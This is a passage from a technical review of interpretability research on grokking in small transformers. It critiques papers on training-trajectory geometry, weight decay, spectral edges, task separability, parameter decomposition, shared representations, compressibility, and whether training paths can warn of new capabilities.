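
However, this measurement cannot distinguish between the tasks, because Xu measures the response in the layers that all three tasks share, before the separate output layers. Moving the weights along a given direction therefore produces the same Δh for a given pair of numbers, whichever task the network is doing. The shared layers also have to support addition, so they should contain additive waves even if the x² + y² output does not use them. Removing those waves and measuring accuracy on x² + y² would directly test whether that task reuses them.

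### Heads, activations and sparse features

Xu also looked for the edge directions with standard interpretability tools and concludes that these tools cannot detect them. Xu first tested whether a direction lies mostly in one attention head. The largest share in any block of weights was about 14%, which Xu compares with an even share of 12.5% among eight heads. But Xu defines the blocks by layer, head and type of matrix, which gives 32 blocks and an even share of about 3%, so the largest block would hold more than four times its even share. The directions are spread out in either case, but perhaps not uniformly.

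Xu also measured how many dimensions of the internal state respond to a small perturbation. The effective rank, calculated here from squared singular values, was about 40 out of 128, so the response isn't confined to a single feature. But its leading component had the cleanest wave in the study (F = 0.67), which means that analysing the activations does reveal some of the structure.

The last test used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each internal state with a few active features from a larger set, here 32 out of 512. For each edge direction, Xu listed the 20 features that changed most and compared the lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one list. The overlap ranged from 0.25 for addition to 0.60 for subtraction. Lists drawn at random from the 512 features would overlap by 0.02, but lists from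 random directions in weight space had average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83. The apparent similarity between edge directions therefore comes from some features changing easily whichever way the weights move.

This control shows why the Fourier results also need a comparison with random directions. Compared with pairs of synthetic directions at matching angles, the edge directions overlapped unusually little in the features they affect (p-values of at least 0.97 for greater overlap). Xu describes this outcome as a failure, but it may mean that the edge directions affect more distinct sets of features than comparable directions do. The test measures only whether different directions share features, not whether any one direction acts on a small, interpretable set.

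### When weight decay supplies the leading direction

The leading direction doesn't have to come from learning. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, measured how much the gradient and weight decay each contribute to the updates along v₁ in networks trained on the nested-bracket and command-translation tasks. The window was five updates instead of 20.

| Task | Gradient share before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
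|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| Commands | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

Xu describes this as a two-phase life cycle, in which the gradient drives the leading direction during learning and weight decay takes over at grokking. The command network fits this description, but the bracket network, which Xu treats as a mixed case, goes back to being mostly gradient-driven.

After grokking, small movements along v₁ had almost no effect on the bracket network's outputs. Yet removing the attention weights' components along v₁ and v₂ reduced accuracy by 58 percentage points on average, while removing those along two random directions did not reduce it. Xu calls this a paradox and proposes that the function depends on the orientation of the edge but not on movement along it.

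A simpler explanation is that the two interventions differ in size. Weight decay moves the weights straight towards zero, so it can contribute to v₁ only if the weights have a part along v₁. If that part is large, removing it deletes much of what the attention layers contain, whereas a small nudge only rescales it slightly. The part along two random directions out of roughly 130,000 would typically be only 0.4% as long as the weights. Xu argues that the result is not an effect of size because both interventions remove two dimensions, but removing the same number of dimensions can remove different amounts of the weights. As with the removal of trajectory components, a fair control would subtract equally long pieces in random directions.

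The explanation also fits the result for a command network trained without weight decay, where removing the leading directions lowered accuracy by only 3 percentage points, compared with 49 in the grokked network. It is also consistent with Xu's experiment turning off weight decay after the bracket network had grokked. Accuracy ended at 97.3%, compared with 98.2% under the usual decay, so the network kept its solution without continued shrinkage.

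Weight decay could affect the modular arithmetic results in the same way, since Xu computed those spectra after grokking in networks with strong decay. Xu describes the gradient's share late in training as high in these networks but gives no figure. If v₁ pointed largely along the attention weights, Xu's 0.5% nudge would mostly scale them up or down slightly. The response would then contain the key frequencies because the attention layers already use them, even if v₁ came entirely from weight decay. Measuring the angle between v₁ and the weights, and repeating the Fourier analysis along the weights' own direction instead of v₁, would show whether this happened.

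## Do the same patterns appear outside modular arithmetic?

Some of these patterns appear on other tasks. When Xu's transformers grok on two other tasks, their query matrices lose rank, but only after test accuracy has risen. The first-component share behaves differently on each task, so it does not reliably predict grokking. A few directions also dominate training in language models with 51 million to 124 million parameters, although these models do not grok. Chance and weight decay would produce much of this dominance.

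### Brackets and commands

The two tasks are the bracket and command tasks described earlier, known as Dyck-1 and SCAN. In Dyck-1, a network reads 24 brackets and gives the nesting depth at each one, so the output for "(()" is 1, 2, 1. Xu trained it on only 50 sequences and tested it on 5,000. In SCAN, one half of the network reads a command and the other half writes the actions. Xu trained this network on 2,048 examples. Both networks had a weight decay of 1.0, but Xu measured their trajectories at a learning rate of 0.001 for Dyck-1 and 0.0001 for SCAN.

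Xu recalculated the centred first-component share throughout training, using all the snapshots up to each point. In one Dyck-1 run, the share peaked at step 600, then fell from about 87% to 52%. On SCAN, it kept rising during and after grokking.

Xu reports that the Dyck-1 decline began 2,300 steps before grokking. This lead comes from a strict definition of grokking, which requires three consecutive evaluations with at least 98% accuracy. The same run first passed 95% at step 600, when the share peaked, so there was no lead by the usual 95% threshold.

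The peak was also calculated from very few snapshots. Xu saved the weights every 200 steps, which gives four snapshots by step 600, including the initial one. A centred random walk has an expected share of 75% with three snapshots and 68% with four, falling towards 61% as the walk gets longer. The share therefore tends to fall early on, even if the path keeps moving in the same way. The measured fall was larger, from 19 percentage points above chance to 9 below.

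Weight decay might explain why the two tasks differ, because it shrinks the initial weights in a straight line, which raises the share while it lasts. On Dyck-1, less than 1% of the initial weights remain after 5,000 steps, so most of the 20,000-step run adds none of this movement. On SCAN, the lower learning rate makes the decay ten times slower, and 67–78% of the initial weights remain when the network first passes 95% accuracy. Xu suggests instead that the SCAN network organises its reading half first, which hides later changes in the writing half. Measuring the share on SCAN at a learning rate of 0.001, where two runs grokked within 2,500 steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

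Xu's papers disagree about modular arithmetic. The single-task study reports that the share rises as the analysis covers more of the run. The later paper cites that study as showing that the share rises during memorisation and then falls before grokking, and groups modular arithmetic with Dyck-1. Either way, the SCAN result rules out a falling share as a general warning sign, as Xu acknowledges.

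The share also varies inconsistently between studies. On Dyck-1 and SCAN, Xu finds shares of 70–90% in networks that grok and 15–30% in networks trained without weight decay, but in the three-task arithmetic study, the networks without decay had the straighter paths. The networks with shares of 15–30% must have kept reversing much of their movement, because a random walk would have a far higher share. The high shares come mainly from the attention matrices, at 70–85%, while the feed-forward matrices have shares of 40–60%, no higher than chance.

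### Does the commutator defect give a better warning?

Xu recommends the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order, as a more general signal. Across the two tasks, Xu detected both a rise in the defect and grokking in 25 runs, and the rise came first in all of them. The length of the lead again depends on the threshold. At the learning rates used for the trajectories, the average lead on Dyck-1 is about 4,700 steps with the strict definition but 800 with the 95% threshold. On SCAN, it falls from about 5,800 steps to 2,000.

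Xu also fits a power law in which the lead grows faster than the time to grok, with exponents of 1.13 for Dyck-1, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.27 for modular arithmetic. An exponent above 1 can occur even if the defect contains no information about when grokking will happen. Suppose the defect always rises at step 1,000. A network that groks at step 2,000 then has a lead of 1,000, and one that groks at step 20,000 has a lead of 19,000. The time to grok is 10 times longer and the lead is 19 times longer, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.28.

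Such a law cannot hold for long runs, because the lead can't exceed the length of the run. The SCAN formula already fails for Xu's slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000. It predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, so the defect would have to rise before training began. The Dyck-1 formula fails in the same way for the slowest Dyck-1 run.

### The query matrices lose rank after grokking

The evidence about rank extends better to tasks outside modular arithmetic. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu compares the two largest singular values of the query matrix in three runs on each task. The table gives the largest divided by the second largest.

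| Task | At grokking onset | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1.09–1.19 | 1,756–3,187 |
| SCAN | 1.02–1.11 | 6.3–12.4 |
| Dyck-1, no weight decay | did not grok | below 1.2 |
| SCAN, no weight decay | did not grok | below 1.1 |

By the end of training, the Dyck-1 query matrices had almost exactly rank one. But most of the drop in rank came after the network had generalised, and Xu concludes that on these tasks the drop is a consequence of grokking, not a precondition. This agrees with the evidence from modular arithmetic, where the effective rank fell fastest after onset.

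As in modular arithmetic, the nearly equal values at onset probably reflect the random initialisation, since about 25–55% of the initial weights remained when the Dyck-1 networks passed 95% accuracy. The comparison runs again had no weight decay, so they cannot show how much of the final low rank depends on learning the task. Networks trained with the same decay but shuffled labels would be a better comparison.

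In modular arithmetic, the query matrix has low rank partly because the network answers only at the equals sign, where the input is always the same. Dyck-1 requires an answer at every bracket, so this explanation doesn't apply there. Counting brackets may need little selective attention, because a network could find the depth by giving every earlier bracket equal weight and subtracting the closing brackets from the opening ones.

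### Does the optimiser produce a persistent drift?

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) studied a 51-million-parameter model trained mainly on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The other tenth of the training sequences tested whether the model could recall a value paired with a codeword. Over 10,000 steps, the first uncentred component accounted for 78–81% of the squared displacement in each layer. Xu calls this component the backbone and attributes it to AdamW.

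A random walk analysed without centring would have a share of 81%, so the size of the backbone doesn't show that training had a persistent direction. Xu also repeated the analysis with every displacement scaled to the same length. The first two components then held 71–72% and about 12%, compared with about 70% and 13% for a random walk analysed in the same way.

Xu's other main evidence is that single gradients barely align with the backbone, with cosines of at most about 0.01, while early updates accumulated over 200 steps have cosines of 0.15–0.32. Accumulation alone would produce such a difference. In a random walk of 50 updates, the early updates have a cosine of about √(2/50), or 0.2, with the first component, because that component is calculated from their sum. If the same walk consists of 10,000 single steps, an early step has a cosine of about √(2/10,000), or 0.014.

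The backbone persists somewhat, though less than its name suggests. The main directions before and after step 4,000 have a cosine of 0.32, compared with nearly zero for two independent random walks in 25 million dimensions. The network also moves back along the backbone after about step 5,100. Weight decay could cause both effects by shrinking the earlier displacement, although Xu also doubled the weight of the codeword task at step 4,000.

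To test the role of the optimiser, Xu trained the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale each parameter's update as AdamW does. The abstract says this eliminated the backbone, but the paths became more one-dimensional. The table covers steps 600 to 2,000, except the validation loss, which is from step 4,000. The last column is an original estimate of how far weight decay alone would have moved the weights.

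| Optimiser | Validation loss | First-component share | Distance moved | Decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.59 | 61.5% | 113.7 | 40–41 |
| SGD | 8.12 | 100% | 40.2 | 40–41 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.10 | 100% | 54.2 | 55 |

The estimate assumes the weights started with GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02. The analysis covers 25,165,824 weights, so their initial length is 0.02 × √25,165,824, or about 100. At Xu's settings, decay removes about 40% of that length during the window in the plain SGD run. In the run with momentum, it removes about 55%, because Xu added the decay to the gradient and a momentum of 0.9 multiplies its effect by ten. The ratio of these two distances, 1.35, matches the measured ratio and doesn't depend on the assumed starting size.

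The SGD networks therefore moved in a straight line because weight decay was shrinking their initial weights toward zero, while they learned little. The comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect on the geometry of learning. A fairer comparison would tune SGD until the model trains well and remove the decay of the initial weights from both paths.

Xu also varied β₂, which sets how long the size of past gradients influences AdamW's updates. Reducing it from 0.99 to 0.80 lowered the first-component share from 83% to 79%. With β₂ at zero, the share was 81%, but the network moved about 1,300 times as far and failed to learn the codeword task. At that setting, AdamW divides by the size of the current gradient alone, so a gradient near zero can cause a huge update. When Xu scaled all displacements to the same length, the drop in share was larger, from 69% to 53%. These results show that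 the optimiser affects the path, but not that AdamW creates its main direction.

### How many update directions stand out?

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) looks at recent updates instead of total displacement. Xu saved the models every 200 steps and usually analysed ten consecutive changes at a time. The spectral edge lies where one singular value of these changes is much larger than the next. For models trained with AdamW, the paper reports two directions above the edge for the TinyStories model and three for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

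Xu explains in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* that these counts come from the ratio that best tracks validation loss. Both papers formally define the edge by the largest ratio instead, which most often gives one direction for TinyStories and two for GPT-2.

How the directions are counted affects the claim that their number depends on the optimiser. For the TinyStories model, Xu reports two directions with AdamW and one with Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each matrix's update nearly equal. The largest-ratio rule also gives one direction for AdamW, so the optimisers differ only if the Muon count comes from the correlation with loss.

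A window of ten updates can span at most ten directions, and the edge can be at most nine because each ratio is between one value and the next. On Dyck-1, the networks grokked so soon that Xu used windows of three updates, so the edge could only be one or two.

Xu gives three reasons why the low counts are not artefacts of the window:

- If the updates were equally random in all directions, every ratio would be close to 1. The ratio at the TinyStories edge peaks at about 1.75.
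- The count stays the same for windows of 10 to 25 updates.
- The ratio rises, levels off and falls during training, which a fixed random model would not reproduce.

The paper rejects the noise model used in the first argument, because the smaller singular values vary hundreds of times more than that model predicts. The second shows only that the largest ratio between consecutive singular values stays in the same position. If the singular values were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest ratio would always come first, even though every direction contributed. The third shows that the updates change over time, but not that they lie in only two or three directions. Xu reports that 14–19 directions are needed for 95% of the variance in GPT-2, so this figure must come from windows longer than ten updates.

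Xu also gives conflicting accounts of the directions below the edge. Xu first describes them as noise, while *Spectral Edge Dynamics* argues that all ten directions carry signal because even the smallest singular value is far above a detection threshold. But pure noise would also far exceed this threshold. With p parameters and independent noise of size ν in each, all ten singular values would be close to ν√p. The threshold is ν(9p)^(1/4), so the singular values would exceed it by a factor of (p/9)^(1/4), or about 65 for these models. The ratios Xu reports have medians of 53 and 56 and a maximum of 63, so they are compatible with pure noise in the weakest directions.

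The edge also gives a developer little information beyond the loss. On GPT-2, it correlates strongly with validation loss, but Xu says it has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly. With longer windows, changes in the edge seem to come before changes in the loss. However, the paper's definition dates each window by its first update, so a longer window includes more updates from after its date. If the correlations use the same dates, this alone could make the edge appear to lead the loss when it actually lags.

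### Training from pretrained weights

In one stage of the GPT-2 experiment, a model pretrained on one collection of web text continued training on another for about 7,800 steps. At this stage's learning rate of 0.00003 and weight decay of 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink the pretrained weights by about 2%. It would shrink the TinyStories model's random initial weights by about 93% over 10,000 steps.

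In fine-tuning with weak decay, ΔW therefore contains mainly what the model learned. After training from scratch with strong decay, ΔW also contains nearly all of the random initial weights, so low-rank fine-tuning is compatible with the full-rank changes in Xu's grokking networks. The 2% lost to decay is still worth correcting for in fine-tuning, because it could matter if the learned change is very small.

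If many models fine-tuned from one pretrained network differ from it in the same few directions, their solutions share a weight subspace. This would not show that each model followed a low-dimensional path during training, because the comparison leaves out the weights between the start and the end. For models trained from different random weights, subtracting those initial weights could hide a shared subspace by adding unrelated noise to each change. Such models can also compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, which puts the same weights in different positions. Researchers would need to match the units and then compare the final weights rather than the changes.

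Xu reports that the edge detected GPT-2's switch to new text within 200–400 steps, or one or two checkpoints. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, so the new text may not have caused the signal. Continuing to train on the original text with the new schedule would show whether the schedule change alone produces it.

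## What do the results imply for claims about internal representation?

The experiments support weaker versions of several of the papers' claims about how networks represent what they learn. A learned algorithm involves several weight matrices, but parts of it can be read from individual matrices. Separately trained networks can share a low-dimensional representation even when their weights look unrelated. The experiments give less support to the practical claims that grokked networks resist compression and editing, and that the training trajectory gives early warning of new capabilities.

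### Can a single matrix reveal the algorithm?

If Xu's holographic account is right, methods that study one weight matrix at a time will miss the algorithm, because it lies in the relations between matrices. Xu suggests tracing the computation through the network's activations instead. The evidence behind this account is that truncating the matrices failed, which is weak evidence because the truncations put random initial weights back into the network.

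The circular algorithm for modular addition is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, because Nanda and colleagues worked it out from weights and activations. The embedding matrix alone shows which frequencies a network uses, but it can't show that the network adds, because later layers combine the waves for the two numbers. Xu also notes that this algorithm runs across the embedding, the attention layer and the output layer. It is spread over several matrices because the calculation has several steps, and each step can still be legible.

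The final weights alone can also reveal coordination between matrices, which Xu's joint decomposition failed to find. Mehendale and Chopra compared the directions that attention writes to with the directions that the feed-forward layer reads from. The mean cosine of the angles between the two subspaces was 0.923, compared with 0.248 for random subspaces. The match was equally close in networks that never grokked, so it doesn't indicate that a network has learned the algorithm.

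Reading the algorithm required knowing which basis to use, and singular value decomposition doesn't supply it. Suppose a matrix carries two waves of different frequencies with equal strength:

W = σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)

Replacing u₁ and u₂ with (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and v₁ and v₂ likewise, gives the same matrix. Each new singular direction mixes both frequencies, although together they span the same subspace. Researchers who have tried singular vectors and principal components on grokking networks report informally that these rarely isolate interpretable parts, even when the algorithm is known. A low rank can therefore show how many dimensions a solution uses without showing what its parts do.

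### Are tasks separable in activations but entangled in weights?

Xu claims that the three-task networks keep their tasks apart in the activations while mixing them in the weights. The main evidence is an ablation experiment. For each task, Xu found the ten directions that dominate the gradients of that task's loss, removed the final weights' components along them, and measured the accuracy on all three tasks. If d is the drop on the targeted task and c is the mean drop on the other two, the selectivity index is

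(d − c) / (d + c)

A drop of 20 percentage points on addition and 0.4 on the other tasks, for example, gives an index of 0.96. Xu reports values above 0.96 in all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Removing the addition directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10–35 points and left the other tasks within 1% of their original accuracy. When Xu removed the directions for addition and multiplication together, accuracy on x² + y² also fell by less than 1%.

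Xu calls this separability in activation space, but the experiment removes directions from the weight vector. The result is therefore evidence that the weights contain task-selective directions, the opposite of Xu's conclusion about them.

The output layers may account for much of the selectivity. Each task has its own, and the gradient of the addition loss is zero in the output layers of the other two tasks. If the ablated vector includes these layers, some of the removed directions can affect only one task by construction. Xu gives a lower index of 0.65–0.88 for the interior of the shared body, so the shared weights are partly selective. At those values, the other tasks lose 6–21% as much accuracy as the targeted one, compared with about 2% at an index of 0.96.

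Xu also reports that the tasks' gradient subspaces overlap by only 0.06–0.12 in each layer. Whether this is low depends on the space in which Xu measured it. If the overlap is a mean squared cosine between ten-dimensional subspaces, two random subspaces would overlap by 10/128, or about 0.08, in a 128-dimensional activation space, but by only about 0.0006 in the space of a 128 × 128 matrix's entries. The tasks' subspaces could therefore overlap about as much as random ones, or far more.

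A similar problem affects the output layers in the multi-task study, where Xu found cosines from −0.01 to 0.008 for the three-task models. Each layer has 12,416 weights, so the cosine between two unrelated layers would typically have a magnitude of about 0.009. A cosine near zero also doesn't show that two layers read different directions. If one layer were a copy of another with its 97 answers randomly relabelled, the two would read the same directions, but their cosine would be close to zero.

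The order in which the tasks generalise is better evidence that they are partly separate. In one three-task run, test accuracy passed 90% at step 17,900 for multiplication, 24,800 for x² + y² and 30,500 for addition. For thousands of steps, the shared weights supported a general solution to one task but not to another. But the gaps vary. In another run with the same weight decay, all three tasks generalised within 1,600 steps of one another.

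Xu's evidence for entanglement is that removing any of the first three trajectory components breaks every task. This can happen even if the tasks use entirely separate weights. Suppose a network has two weights, one for each task, and training moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in a straight line. Removing the only trajectory component sets both weights to zero and breaks both tasks, while removing the direction (1, 0) breaks only the first. Trajectory components show which weights changed together during training, but those weights may still serve separate tasks.

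### Choosing components by their effects

Parameter decomposition looks for directions in weight space that correspond to separate parts of a computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes components that add up to the network's weights and span as few matrices and ranks as possible. A component may cross several matrices, so the method doesn't require each mechanism to be in a single matrix.

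Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Storing each component as a full weight vector would take as much memory as the model itself. They instead split each matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Unlike singular directions, the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Pieces from different matrices can then be grouped into larger components.

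A second network estimates how important each piece is for each input. Training rewards a decomposition that needs few pieces per input and whose unimportant pieces can be deleted, fully or partly, in any combination without changing the output. Testing combinations matters because two pieces might contribute +5 and −5 to the same output. Deleting both would change nothing, but deleting either one would change the output by 5, so both count as important. The method searches for the combinations of deletions that change the output most and trains the decomposition to reduce their effect.

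The result had about 10,000 active pieces across 24 matrices, and an average of 205 pieces were important at each position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most pieces were interpretable without grouping, and that those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. If this holds up, parts of a single matrix can have recognisable functions even when the full computation involves many matrices.

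The decomposition is still approximate. With all the pieces active, the model's loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. When pieces were kept or removed according to their estimated importance, the loss rose to 2.94–3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. The reconstruction also held up through about 20 steps of a search for harmful deletions but broke down by 160. Some pieces estimated to be unimportant therefore matter in certain combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it might not be desirable for a decomposition to withstand such a search completely.

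This approach separates the number of directions a matrix has from the number each input uses, two quantities that rank combines. A full-rank matrix can consist of simple parts. For example, suppose a network receives one of 128 symbols, each represented by its own coordinate, and copies it with a 128 × 128 identity matrix. The matrix has full rank, but each input uses only one rank-one piece.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes the dependence on the input explicit. Each piece reads a direction v, writes a direction u, and has a function g that determines when it takes part. For an input x, it contributes g(v·x)u to the output. The matrix contains u and v, but g depends on the surrounding text, so a full description of the mechanism needs activations as well as weights.

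These methods may be less suited to the networks that grok modular addition. The methods separate the parts of a network that different inputs use, but the circular algorithm uses all its key frequencies for every pair of numbers. Xu's three-task networks also compute all three answers for every pair, so researchers looking for task-specific parts would have to estimate each part's importance separately for each output layer.

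### Why different weights can compute the same function

A network's hidden coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose a linear network computes y = W₂W₁x, and let R be any rotation. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ leaves the function unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity and

W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x

For example, let W₁ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and W₂ be (2, 0), so the network outputs twice its first input. After a quarter turn of the hidden coordinates, the two matrices become

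RW₁ = [0 −1; 1 0], W₂Rᵀ = (0, 2)

The output is still twice the first input, so the two networks compute the same function. But if we flatten each matrix into a list of numbers, the cosine between the old and new versions is zero.

The rotation doesn't change the singular values of either matrix, so ranks can be compared directly between networks. Comparing hidden directions requires aligning the coordinates first.

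Nonlinear operations limit how hidden units can be transformed without changing the network's function. If a network squares each hidden unit separately, the units can still be reordered, but most rotations would change the function.

### Do separately trained networks share a representation?

Mehendale and Chopra tested this with their MLPs, which differed only in their random seeds. They fed one network's hidden activations into the output layer of another. Without alignment, accuracy was 1.0%, the same as guessing. It rose to 95.8% after they rotated the first network's activations to match the second's as closely as possible.

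The networks that learned addition share something specific to that task. The fitted rotation has thousands of adjustable numbers, but that flexibility alone doesn't explain the alignment. Mehendale and Chopra fitted the rotation on training inputs and measured accuracy on test inputs, and the same procedure failed in three controls. Accuracy was 0.6% with activations from an untrained network, 0.7% with those from a network trained on random labels, and 1.4% with those from a network that had learned multiplication.

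The grokked networks share only part of their representation. Mehendale and Chopra also measured linear CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations match up to rotation and overall scale. It was 0.096 between grokked networks, lower than the 0.142 between two untrained ones. Suppose each network has one shared feature with variance 1 and one private feature with variance 3, and the private features are uncorrelated. Their CKA is 1/(1² + 3²), or 0.1. A rotation can still line up the shared feature exactly, and an output layer that ignores the private one will work in either network. The transfer result and the low CKA are therefore compatible if the shared part accounts for little of the total variation.

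The weights of networks trained from different seeds differ by more than a rotation of the hidden coordinates. The leading 60 input directions of the first layer overlapped between seeds by 0.466, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. Rotating the hidden units wouldn't change these directions, because they lie in the input space, where the coordinates are the same for every network. A more likely reason for the low overlap is that each network favours different frequencies. The networks' strongest frequencies coincided about as often as random choices would, although each network used nearly all the frequencies to some extent.

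### Schiffman's algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for shared structure directly in the activations. The method selects directions along which the activations vary and to which the outputs are sensitive, and these directions span a subspace called a core. It then tests whether the core is sufficient, meaning that the network still works when it keeps only the activations inside the core, and necessary, meaning that accuracy falls to about chance when the core is removed.

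The simplest test used three one-layer transformers trained on sequences drawn from four symbols. Each symbol repeated with 75% probability and was otherwise followed by the next symbol in a cycle, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. Guessing would give 25%. Schiffman found a three-dimensional core in each network's 64-dimensional activations. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, while removing it reduced accuracy to 24–26%.

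The cores lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with overlaps of about 0.03. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would overlap by 3/64, or about 0.05, so the cores' positions were unrelated. But their contents matched when Schiffman compared them using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates that agree best between two networks. In a larger set of 12 networks, even the third-best combination had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for untrained networks.

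Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts each core state from the previous one, and its eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the symbols. However, any three coordinates that linearly encode the current symbol would give the same eigenvalues, because the symbols follow that process. The match therefore shows that the core tracks the symbol accurately, but not that the network applies the fitted rule.

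The task also largely determines the number of dimensions. Four equally common symbols span three dimensions once the average is subtracted. This makes it less surprising that different networks converge on the same core.

Schiffman's networks had more freedom on addition modulo 53, and the frequencies they learned varied from run to run. Cores formed as the networks grokked, and all the cores represented the numbers by rotation, so the runs shared a kind of algorithm.

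### When a solution spreads after grokking

Schiffman's addition cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 with continued weight decay. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to break performance rose sharply. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

Weight decay can favour such redundancy for the same reason it can favour a higher-rank matrix, as shown earlier. Four frequencies of strength 1/4 each can give the correct answer the same advantage as one frequency of strength 1, and if the four occupy separate directions in the weights, their total squared norm is only a quarter as large.

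This complicates the link between generalisation and low rank. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers relied mainly on about four frequencies when training ended, on average about 13,000 steps after grokking began. Schiffman trained for roughly 60,000 steps in total and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may encourage redundancy. Training Mehendale and Chopra's transformers for longer would show whether they continue to rely on so few frequencies.

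Schiffman uses the same argument to predict that the delay before grokking falls as the number of available frequencies rises. The delay was shorter with a larger modulus. But if the fraction of pairs used for training stays fixed, a larger modulus also means more training data, which shortens the delay too.

### What would make grokked networks compressible?

Xu argues that low-rank compression may fail on grokked networks because each matrix uses its full rank. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers are evidence against this as a general rule. Storing an m × n matrix at rank k takes k(m + n) numbers. At the accuracy ranks Mehendale and Chopra measured, the embedding, the unembedding and the two feed-forward matrices would together take about 18,000 numbers instead of 156,000.

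That figure is only a potential saving until someone truncates all four matrices together and measures accuracy.

For a 128 × 128 matrix, the low-rank form saves space only below rank 64. If the trained matrices in Xu's networks needed 80–100 directions, this method could not compress them, but Xu's truncations of ΔW do not establish whether they do.

### Can editing the weights remove a capability?

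Xu suggests that a capability spread across a network's weights would be hard to remove by editing individual matrices. The difficulty is keeping the network's other capabilities, since a crude change to one matrix can destroy them all.

Xu's selectivity experiment gives some reason for optimism, because removing ten directions reduced accuracy on one task by 10–35 points and barely affected the others. But the model kept most of its accuracy on the targeted task. The directions may also lie partly in that task's output layer, and removing that part would leave the task knowledge in the shared body intact.

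Redundancy is another obstacle. The accuracy rank and output rank count how many directions are sufficient for a task, but many more may have to be removed before the model fails at it. Schiffman found this in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The models had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last word, 7–21 dimensions were sufficient for choosing the name, but removing them left most of the ability intact. To disrupt it, Schiffman had to remove 16–143 dimensions across two positions in the sentence.

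Subject-verb agreement, a simpler grammatical ability, depended on a single direction in all six models. Reversing the activations along that direction made the models choose plural verbs for singular subjects and singular verbs for plural ones. For "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and the probability of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman changed the activations while the model was running, so these results show that a behaviour can be controlled, but not that the weights have lost it.

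Bushnaq and colleagues edited weights by hand, using their decomposition to rewrite part of how the small language model predicts emotions. They present this as a proof of concept. A convincing removal would have to reduce the targeted ability to chance on varied inputs, leave other abilities intact, and not be quickly reversed by a little further training.

### Can the training path warn of new capabilities?

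Xu also proposes monitoring trajectory components during fine-tuning as an early warning of changes in capability. The main support comes from a different measure, the commutator defect, which rose before grokking in all 42 conditions of the multi-task study. But 27 of these conditions come from nine three-task runs, each counted once per task although its tasks share one defect curve, so there are only 24 separate runs. The defect is still unlikely to have risen first by chance, but the evidence is much weaker than Xu's p-value of 2⁻²⁷ for the three-task results implies.

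The length of the warning varies too much to be useful, as it did in the single-task runs. In two-task networks with a weight decay of 0.5, the defect rose at about step 15,400 and grokking followed at 16,200. In three-task networks with a weight decay of 0.1, it rose at about step 5,000 and grokking followed at 152,000.

False alarms are a separate problem. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure, computed without test labels, of how strongly each hidden unit or embedding coordinate concentrates on one frequency. In the transformers, it rose before onset in nearly every run that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that didn't. In the MLPs, it rose in all five networks trained on random labels. The measure would have looked like an excellent predictor if they had counted only the successful runs.

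Trajectory components could also miss a new capability if used as a monitor, because they describe directions in which the weights have already moved, and the capability may depend on a small movement in another direction. A useful monitor would need directions and an alarm threshold fixed in advance, and a known false-alarm rate in comparable runs that gain no new capability. It would also have to warn earlier or more reliably than direct tests for the capability.

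Xu suggests that holographic encoding could explain why capabilities sometimes appear suddenly in large language models, since a capability would be absent until all the necessary relations between matrices were in place. Schiffman gives a simpler explanation. An answer becomes correct when its score exceeds that of the best wrong answer, so accuracy can jump while the weights change smoothly. The circular algorithm also forms gradually, well before the onset of grokking. Measuring this partial progress might give a useful warning, but it would require knowing which algorithm to look for.
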